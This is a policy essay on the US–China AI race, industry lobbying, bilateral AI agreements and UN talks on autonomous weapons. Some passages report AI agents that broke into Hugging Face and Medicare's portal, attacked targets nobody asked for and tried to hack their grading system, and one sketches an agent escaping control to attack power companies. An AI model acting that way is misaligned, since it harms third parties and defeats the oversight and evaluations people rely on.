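The Trump administration does not seem to act as if AGI would decide everything. In 2025 it let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips to China, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes, and it later allowed sales of the H200 under certain conditions. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that winning meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack". By that definition, the race is for customers, and selling chips to China counts as progress.

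Officials do take some dangers seriously. In April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In June the US government banned two newer Anthropic models for a couple of weeks, fearing that people could bypass their safeguards. It had to use export-control law because no law deals specifically with AI safety.

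Unlike loss of control, hacking is a familiar threat, but the two had already occurred together by the time Trump spoke of a hoax. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026), the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei thought people could easily underrate the episode because nobody was hurt and the damage was small.

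There are respectable reasons to doubt the danger. James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. But disbelief cannot explain British policy, because the country's AI minister says he is "incredibly worried" about human extinction.

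### What the companies asked for

Technology companies have told Washington for years that regulating them would help China. Transformer's investigation, which draws largely on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, goes back to 2018. Mark Zuckerberg was testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data. He argued that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind their Chinese competitors. Companies and investors have since used the argument for many purposes:

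- In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing a Californian bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models. Visitors read that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's planned AI policy. It invoked China in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.
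- A group funded by Meta ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race with China. Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead.
- OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million. It supports candidates friendly to AI and opposes policies that it thinks would help China gain superiority.

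The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, found the same argument in earlier campaigns against a federal data-protection law and antitrust reforms. Transformer also lists officials with industry ties. For example, Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, was a managing director at Scale AI.

All this shows what the companies wanted and how close they were to power. It is weaker evidence that they changed policy, because Trump might have made the same decisions without them.

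In May 2026, Trump was about to sign an order creating a voluntary system for the government to examine the most capable models before release. He called it off hours before the ceremony, telling reporters that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump calls off AI executive order* (2026). Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order* cites anonymous accounts that Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks had pressed him at the last minute. *Trump delays AI order over concerns about China race* (Freifeld, Godoy and colleagues, 2026) adds that the industry's advocates feared it would lose profits if the order delayed new models.

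The draft order had asked companies to submit models 90 days before release. The order Trump signed on 2 June asks them to allow the government up to 30 days (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). If the accounts of the lobbying are accurate, a few phone calls may have shortened the time government testers get with each new model by two months.

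But companies in the industry have different interests. Chip controls hurt Nvidia, which calls them misguided, while Anthropic has campaigned for tighter ones. People worried about catastrophe also helped shape policy on the AI race. Transformer's main funder, then called Open Philanthropy, paid for research institutes that influenced Biden's chip controls, as the article discloses.

Transformer includes no reply from the companies, but they have defended themselves elsewhere. OpenAI told the government that American AI built on democratic principles should prevail over authoritarian Chinese AI. According to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*, Amodei wrote that failing to build the technology could place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", but that building it too fast was reckless. Transformer accepts that some advocates of the race sincerely believe in it, and an argument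 can be true even if the people making it profit from it.

In September 2026, several of the companies' leaders went from asking for speed to asking for restraint. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call to slow down, and Musk indicated agreement. Trump refused. Sacks, who had left his post by then, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals. He also pointed out that a company frightened by its own models could slow down without anyone's permission. Trump had given way to executives' earlier requests for speed, so his refusal suggests that lobbying works best when it supports what a president already wants.

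### Can talk of a race create one?

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, concludes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. He worries that the story could come true if Chinese leaders respond to it by racing.

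The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, while Chinese and foreign specialists were meeting in Shanghai. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. One remark doesn't establish a trend, but it shows how American language could weaken the Chinese officials and scientists whom Washington would need for any agreement.

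Verity Harding, DeepMind's first global head of policy, makes a related argument about American and European leaders. She directs the Cambridge project that published the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays. Harding accepts that countries will compete over AI but objects to the idea of a finish line. Since nobody knows where it is, leaders who believe in it learn only the rule quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*: "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up". A leader who thinks this way will find it hard to see shared safety research as anything but helping a rival.

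Among the other contributors, Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, describes how domestic pressures can lock states into competitions as firmly as real strategic need does. Martha Lane Fox, a technology entrepreneur and member of the House of Lords, points to aviation, where companies compete while sharing strict safety standards. By contrast, Taro Kono, a former Japanese foreign minister, warns that middle powers can lose influence if they become complacent about new technology.

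He and Heeks reviewed academic and policy writing on an "AI cold war" and reported a similar criticism, that the narrative exaggerates China's abilities and encourages self-reinforcing militarisation.

The effect of race language is difficult to test because nobody can observe the same government without it. Kendall clearly explained how rivals rush to build a technology first, and two months later she gave a speech on winning the race, so the phrase had not kept her from understanding the problem. A better comparison may not help much either. Harding recommends the Space Race as a model because diplomacy eventually gave that rivalry some rules, but America's AI Action Plan used the same comparison to argue for fewer rules.

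### Is China racing for the same goal?

The first two explanations for racing assume that the rival has the same goal as the United States. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing to AGI. Its leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and most of their influential advisers doubted that current methods would achieve it. The state's main programme, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

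Transformer reported little change by spring 2026. China's new five-year plan promised only to "explore development paths" for general AI, and the government had not gathered the country's computing power into one large project. China's top economic planning body compared AI to steam engines and electricity. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that do want to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

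The evidence on the other side mostly concerns companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. According to IT Brief New Zealand, DeepSeek's chief executive has complained that the problem was bans on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Low spending may therefore reflect American restrictions rather than modest aims. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people linked to Alibaba had used 151 million exchanges with Claude to try to copy its abilities into Alibaba's own model. Anthropic has an interest in tighter controls on Chinese rivals, but copying on that scale would suggest that Alibaba wants to catch up.

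Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the article in The Wire China and the paper behind Transformer's article, so the two articles are not independent. Public plans could also conceal a secret programme. The United States would also pass some of the tests used to argue that China is not racing, because Washington has not built a Manhattan Project for AGI either. Companies in both countries are pursuing AGI, with much more money on the American side.

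The Chinese state probably wants AI throughout its economy and armed forces, while its leading companies try to match the best American models as fast as their chip supply allows. If so, the United States has less reason to rush, since no national Chinese project appears to be about to win. A long American pause would still be risky, because Chinese companies skilled at copying could catch up.

### Hurrying when the situation does not reward it

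Even if everyone is hurrying, hurrying may be a mistake. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026), a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that people confuse what AI developers are doing with what is in their interest. Grace asks readers to imagine champions playing chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. The champions really are playing chess, but that is a badly mistaken strategy for winning prizes.

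Grace's main analogy is of several cities, each dragging a large wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can do the same. Each horse may contain treasure or hostile soldiers, so a neighbour pulling hard is not a good enough reason to pull harder. Grace thinks this matters because people use the race to justify imposing huge risks on others and giving up on coordination. Those justifications hold only if moving faster is actually an advantage.

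A defender of racing can argue that a rival's AI could harm every country, so a government gains little safety by not building its own. The size of that gain depends on whether the risks are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that two countries each build an AI system with a 20 per cent chance of destroying everyone. If the risks are independent, the combined risk is 36 per cent, and one country could cut it to 20 per cent by not building. If both systems share the same flaw, one country's restraint achieves much less. American and Chinese developers use broadly similar methods, so the benefit of restraint probably falls between these two cases.

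### Could a lead buy time for safety?

An informed government could still choose to race because it cares about safety. It might reason that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever the government does, and that a developer with a rival close behind has no time for caution. A country well ahead could slow down at the most dangerous moment and stay ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to do extra safety work, then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

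Amodei's 2026 proposal follows the same logic. He thinks that if China doesn't slow down too, the US can slow down only as far as its lead allows. To protect that lead, he wants to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China, and to stop smuggling and the copying of American models.

A simpler argument for racing also comes from deterrence. In a Harvard student debate described in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, one team argued that technological inferiority was the most dangerous risk, so an imperfect strategy now was better than a perfect one later. Their opponents replied that speed alone does not produce security, because new abilities could spread faster than institutions can govern them.

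Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan needs several things to go right. The United States would have to avoid a preventive attack and a dictatorship at home, and impose its terms on China without unacceptable losses. Its leaders would also have to want to use the lead to work on safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration wants to.

The record so far supports that last doubt. In May 2026 Trump cited the lead as his reason for refusing a voluntary review, rather than using it to make time for one. The June order may use up to 30 days of the lead per model, if companies agree. The best example of using the lead for safety is the brief ban on Anthropic's two models, when the government held back some of the country's most advanced AI. That took about two weeks and was over hacking concerns. The Pentagon's January strategy uses the lead for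 faster deployment, and chip sales to China give up part of it for revenue and market share.

Aschenbrenner meant the lead to be used when AI rapidly improves itself, and a supporter of the strategy could say that time has not come. But Amodei says that process has already begun at Anthropic and OpenAI, and he fears that AI agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months. He would like an extra year or two for safety research. Zhang (2026) writes that Washington long assumed it would keep a large and lasting lead, yet Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke judged that Chinese models had matched the Western frontier in 2024. If the lead is only a few months, the rest of the time Amodei wants would have to come from an agreement.

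A government that meant to use its lead to slow down could say in advance what would make it do so, and for how long. The Trump administration has not publicly done this.

### Telling ignorance, disbelief and choice apart

A government that races may not know the danger, may not believe in it, or may have accepted it on purpose. The same speeches are compatible with all three, but other evidence would differ:

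| | Ignorance | Disbelief | Deliberate trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal papers | Silence on the risk of racing | Reasons for thinking it negligible | Estimates of both risks, compared |
| After a serious accident | A new policy once officials learn of it | Little change until denial becomes difficult | Change if the estimates change |
| A rival's checkable offer to slow down | Indifference | Refusal, since slowing down gains nothing | Serious negotiation |
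| Use of a lead | No plan | More speed, or sales | Time reserved for safety, on stated conditions |

Ignorance is now the least plausible explanation for Washington's behavior. Trump has heard the warnings from the heads of the leading companies and has said publicly that he doesn't believe them. Biden's advisers seem more to have made a trade-off, although the concerns Axios journalists listed did not include loss of control. Hegseth also made a trade-off, but his sentence has no estimates behind it, so it could as easily be a slogan as a calculation.

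One administration can include people with each of these views. Serena Booth, a computer scientist who advised a Democratic-led Senate committee on AI policy, told the Los Angeles Times that the confusion over the May order came from divisions within the government. An official who wants to go fast for commercial or electoral reasons also has a motive to doubt the warnings, and more evidence may not persuade him.

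The Pentagon's new committee on advanced AI may provide better evidence when it reports to Congress. If its members estimate how moving fast affects safety and still recommend it, their report will be much stronger evidence of a deliberate choice than anything Hegseth has published.

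## What have the United States and China agreed?

The United States and China have promised to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons and agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. American officials say the two countries also agreed that people must be involved in major military decisions. None of these agreements limits how fast either country builds AI or gives either a way to check on the other.

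### First steps under Biden

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials said beforehand that their own policies were not up for negotiation, and the meeting produced no joint statement. In their separate accounts, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry.

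Biden and Xi Jinping went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their official accounts. It was easy to agree to, since neither leader is likely to want a machine to make that decision. But China had suspended nuclear arms-control talks four months earlier over American weapons sales to Taiwan, so even an easy agreement on a nuclear subject was unusual.

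The promise covers only the decision, not the warnings it would be based on, as did the declaration the National Security Commission on AI had proposed.

### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, but only China announced a result. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quoted a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman as saying that the leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) listed aircraft, beef and poultry but did not mention AI. Trump confirmed in July that he and Xi had discussed AI, according to Asia Times (2026).

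China had a new reason to want such talks. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute attributes part of the momentum for talks to the hacking capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Chinese officials at first treated the model as American hype, or as a pretext for denying China access. They then began to worry that American companies could build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telephone networks and logistics exposed. That worry can lead a government to want crisis communication even with a rival it does not trust.

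The American motive was less clear. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led for the United States, said in May that he doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead. He expected to build American practices and values into the rules and then spread them to the world, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If talks depend on a lead, each side has a reason to get ahead before it talks. Chinese commentators were suspicious too. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no movement on access to technology, which China wanted most.

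In September Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York, a few days before Xi's visit to Washington. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the Americans proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents related to national security. On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI as it was and that this was "China's position also". Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

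The White House's account of the summit contained two commitments, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes:

- a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November
- a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents"

"Super intelligence" here is Trump's name for AI in general.

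*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications. The Chinese account put more weight on joint action. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reported that Xi told Trump the two sides could continue their dialogue and together prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

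Bessent described a more practical agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Trump's June order leaves pre-release testing voluntary for American companies.

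### How an incident channel works

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. That line was a pair of teleprinters, which let each side write in its own language and gave the other time to translate and think. The two governments set it up in June 1963, after communicating too slowly during the Cuban missile crisis, when American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

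The hotline between Washington and Moscow was first put to serious use during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson sent aircraft towards it. He told Moscow what they were for, so that Soviet commanders would not have to guess and conclude that the United States was joining the war. The message did not limit what either side could build or do.

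An AI channel would serve the same purpose. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes its controls and starts breaking into Chinese power companies. Chinese officials would see an attack from American computers and might assume that Washington had ordered it. For the channel to help, several things would have to happen quickly:

1. The company notices what its agent is doing and tells the US government.
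2. American officials decide that the incident is serious enough to report, and tell Beijing what the agent is and what it may attack next.
3. Chinese officials compare the message with what they can see on their own networks.
4. If they believe it, they hold back from retaliating while the company shuts the agent down.

The process could fail at the start, because a government cannot warn a rival about an accident it does not know about. Even Australia, the victim of the Medicare breach, learned of it only months later.

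A government might also choose to say nothing. To explain how an agent escaped, American officials might have to reveal a weakness that Chinese hackers could use, or an ability that Chinese developers want to copy. The other side might also doubt the explanation, because a government that had launched a deliberate attack could use the channel to call it an accident. Soviet ships could check Johnson's message by watching where his aircraft went, but investigators may need weeks to work out who directed a cyberattack, and log files are easier to fake than an aircraft's movements.

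In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The American and Chinese governments have published nothing comparable for AI. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which events would count as "SI incidents" or what each side would tell the other. The term could cover both an agent that steals a password and one that disables a missile-warning radar.

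The White House gave no opening date for the channel, and in November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Opening the channel would not guarantee that both sides use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two ministries already had a telephone link.

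### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. This would be the broadest promise yet, but no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

In the Chinese account, Xi did not mention military decisions. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state newspaper's report based on Xinhua, he called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xi may have agreed to more in private than his officials wanted to publish, or Bessent may have made a general phrase more specific. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports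 that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", which supports Bessent's account a little but adds no detail. The Lima promise is better supported because both governments published it.

Bessent also gave the promise three different wordings in one interview, all of which appear in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. People should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". And no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. These would permit different things:

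| | Any military decision | Major military actions | Launching a major operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's defences shoot down a missile automatically | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| An officer launches a large drone attack and the drones choose their targets | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed |
| An officer approves hundreds of targets a day that a machine suggests | Allowed, if approval counts as involvement | Allowed | Allowed |
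| A machine starts a major attack with nobody's approval | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The broadest wording would require both countries to give up automatic defences that navies have used for decades, so they can hardly have meant it literally. The narrowest wording would forbid almost nothing that either country is known to want. The middle wording depends on what "major" means, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the two governments still have to define the word. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it.

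Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council welcomed the idea but told VOA that the limits had to be clear, or commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever a machine recommended. He said China's armed forces were already trying to use AI to decide faster than their opponents. He also thought specialists had produced too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or widen a war. Such scenarios would help negotiators decide which actions count as major by showing where a person's judgement could still stop the escalation.

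The understanding does not fit easily with the Pentagon's April targeting guidance, and Hegseth does not appear to have issued any public order to carry out the understanding. Congress could give it some force. In June Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability and judgement in military AI, but Frudd reports that neither has passed.

### New chip restrictions in the same week

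On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips had been renting computing power from data centres abroad. Under the rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Leading developers train their models on tens of thousands of chips or more.

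The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if a data centre later starts serving such customers. Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too. The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi.

Bessent was involved in both the talks with China and the chip restrictions. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the announcement, which said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury, his own department, and the National Security Council. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The summit still went ahead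 warmly, and the two leaders talked about AI. But the restrictions may have made it harder for Chinese officials to argue at home that cooperation brings any reward, since looser chip controls had been one of Xi's main requests in September.

Neither government has offered to slow down. Bessent insisted after Shenzhen that the United States had to stay ahead. Trump, who had rejected guardrails in the autumn, said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he also warned at Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. Xi's language is more cautious, but China is building its own chips, and Lee expects Beijing to pursue rules while also deploying AI agents faster, because it sees them as a chance to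 leap ahead.

Bessent argued that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". He is right in one sense, because a country can build AI as fast as it likes and still require an officer to approve an attack. But competition would tempt it to remove the officer, as Robert Work foresaw in 2016, so the promise would be hardest to keep when it mattered most.

### A warning from China's security minister

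Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, has described the competition as "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers". His article, published in a journal run by the country's internet regulator, called for global rules on AI. TechRadar's *'New arena for strategic rivalry'* interprets this as a warning about a new arms race. Chen listed five risks: hostile propaganda, attacks on important infrastructure, data leaks, a widening development gap, and espionage.

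Chen's concern is probably real. He runs China's main civilian intelligence service and was writing in an official Chinese journal, where he had less reason to tailor his words to Americans than he would at a summit. His fear that better models make disruptive cyberattacks easier also matches the change in Chinese thinking that Lee describes.

But most of the dangers on Chen's list come from foreigners. He warned of "hostile forces" and foreign spies, and blamed a few unnamed powers for cutting up the supply chain and creating a monopoly of closed systems. Easier access to American chips and models would address that last complaint. He also wanted public warnings that name states using AI for espionage or disinformation. His position is diplomatically useful to China, which has been presenting itself as the responsible power and launched its own international AI organisation in July. Like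 the American commission on AI in 2021, Chen saw danger in the rivalry but expected the other side to cause it, and his article does not suggest that Chinese haste might be part of the problem.

### Which dangers do the agreements reduce?

Bessent's speech acknowledged more clearly than any other senior Trump official has that winning the AI race would not remove every danger. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", which could lead to war even if neither government wanted one and the United States was far ahead. His government's memorandum on AI in national security had not included the task of setting up such a channel.

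However, his understanding seems partial. After Shenzhen he told CNBC that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models". By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Medicare's portal and Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had entered outside systems during tests. An official who expects only Chinese models to cause trouble will see the channel as a way to receive warnings, but the United States may have to send the first one.

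The agreements have also required little of the United States. As far as the public knows, it has given up no weapons, delayed no models and shared no secrets. The agreements can still be useful, since the hotline to Moscow also required little and was useful. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, called the trade boards that the two leaders created in May "a management device" rather than a settlement, and the same is true of the AI channel.

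What the two countries have agreed could help most by preventing accidental escalation. Two governments are less likely to mistake a runaway program for an act of war if they have named officials to call and have practised calling them. The Lima promise may also help a little by making each side less afraid that the other's nuclear forces will act on their own. The Shenzhen understanding would help more if the two governments wrote it down and specified which actions it covered. They could do both without slowing any AI project. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later in December and could take these steps then.

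Accidents are harder to prevent by agreement. If American and Chinese testers learn from each other, both countries might catch faults they would otherwise miss. In Carlsmith's terms, each could safely build somewhat more capable AI. But better testing methods do not help a military that skips tests to save time, and the agreements do not protect time for testing.

The two governments would use the channel for a loss of control only after something had gone wrong. That might be soon enough to help with an AI agent that a company can still shut down, especially one that has spread to computers in both countries. But if nobody could switch off a superintelligence, the governments could do little more than tell each other about it. To lower that risk, they would have to hold back the most capable systems until researchers knew how to control them, and neither government has put that on the dialogue's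 agenda.

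## What have wider international negotiations achieved?

Western governments have been discussing military AI with the rest of the world for more than a decade. Most of them have voted for United Nations resolutions that mention the risk of an arms race, but none has accepted a binding treaty limit specific to military AI. Since 2025, the United States has voted against resolutions much like those it used to support.

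### The talks on autonomous weapons

The longest-running talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members first discussed autonomous weapons in 2014. The treaty now has 128 members, including the United States, Russia and China. They decide by consensus, and WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* points out that any single country can therefore block an agreement.

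Working by consensus slows the talks, but it also helps keep the major military powers involved. A stricter treaty without the United States, Russia and China would leave out the countries most able to build these weapons and mostly bind countries that had no plans to build them.

In 2023 the members told a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. An "instrument" could be a treaty or a statement of good intentions, which allowed governments that opposed a treaty to help write the text.

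Under the experts' draft, countries would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used within the laws of war, for example because nobody can predict or limit their effects. They would regulate the rest, if necessary by restricting what a weapon may attack, how long it may operate and over what area. They would also have to test these weapons and train their users. Countries would probably regulate a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles for a few minutes on the open sea, but ban a drone that roams a city for a week and attacks anyone who resembles a fighter, since its operator could not know whom it would kill.

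Delegates disagreed about what limits to set on autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, recorded complaints that the draft no longer included earlier language on predictability and reliability. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on all unpredictable autonomous weapons and on any that directly target people. The United States prefers the phrase "human judgment" and has long resisted adding the word "control".

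During a session in March 2026, the number of states in favour of negotiating on the basis of the draft rose within a week from more than 40 to more than 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. By August the supporters included 66 of the treaty's members, just over half. The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. In Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, the head of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of having tried to weaken it.

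### The Review Conference of November 2026

The treaty's members then met for five days in November to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules to limit killing by machines without human control. Three of the seven are EU members, but Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Australia did not sponsor the proposal.

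Early on 21 November the conference reached a weaker agreement, under which the experts will spend two more years developing an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC described the outcome as a missed opportunity.

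Both reactions are fair. The experts are now allowed to draft an instrument, which they could not do before. But António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, and members now have until 2028 to decide whether they want one. If the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command keeps to its schedule, it should by then have been partly operational for about a year.

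Campaigners blamed Russia for most of the obstruction and said the United States also wanted fewer restrictions. Under a consensus rule, a government that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet while another blocks it. Some Western governments may have been relieved by the result, but it is impossible to tell which from the outcome alone.

Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A binding treaty is harder to abandon than a voluntary commitment, but in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland began leaving the mine treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

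A treaty on autonomous weapons would also deal with only part of an arms race. The CCW talks are mainly about the laws of war, which protect civilians and limit soldiers' suffering. Two countries could each build drones that obeyed those laws and still cut their testing short, or end up in an exchange of automatic fire that neither chose. A ban would remove some weapons from the competition, but inspectors would struggle to verify it, since a software update might let a drone fire without waiting for approval.

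### Votes in the General Assembly

No country can block a resolution in the UN General Assembly, so votes there show more clearly what each government wants. These resolutions are non-binding recommendations. Governments vote in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and then in the full Assembly.

| Subject and date | For, against, abstaining | United States | Britain and France | Germany, Canada and Australia |
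|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 22 December 2023 | 152–4–11 | For | For | For |
| Military AI, November 2024 (committee) | 165–2–6 | For | For | For |
| Autonomous weapons, 2 December 2024 | 166–3–15 | For | For | For |
| Autonomous weapons, 1 December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Against | For | For |
| Military AI, 1 December 2025 | 167–5–5 | Against | For | For |
| AI in nuclear command, 1 December 2025 | 118–9–44 | Against | Against | Probably abstained |

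Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) notes that the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons acknowledges "the risk of an emerging arms race". That year's text on military AI lists an arms race, miscalculation and escalation among the dangers, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The Biden administration therefore endorsed a warning about an arms race within weeks of publishing Memorandum 25, whose public text did not mention one.

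A vote for a long resolution is weak evidence that a government believes every clause, because diplomats accept wording they would not have chosen, especially when it creates no obligations. Human Rights Watch also reports that the United States vigorously opposed using the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons to start treaty negotiations, so the text it voted for already left out what it most disliked.

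In 2025 the Trump administration opposed even that kind of text, voting against the new resolution on autonomous weapons and the one on military AI. The autonomous weapons resolution asked CCW members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* quotes the American explanation that the military AI text risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralised control over a critical technology".

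That resolution led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes them as the first such gathering under UN auspices. A government that took the risk of racing seriously would have had little to lose by attending, though American diplomats may reasonably have worried about where the talks would lead, since treaties often begin with informal talks.

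### The vote on nuclear command

The United States, Britain, France and Russia opposed the resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Germany, Canada and Australia rely on American nuclear protection, which gave them a reason not to side openly against the United States.

In 2022 the three Western nuclear powers had jointly promised to keep people in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons, so they can hardly have objected to human control in itself. But a government can interpret its own promise as it likes, while a UN resolution encourages other countries to ask what is inside its command systems, which are among a nuclear state's most closely guarded secrets.

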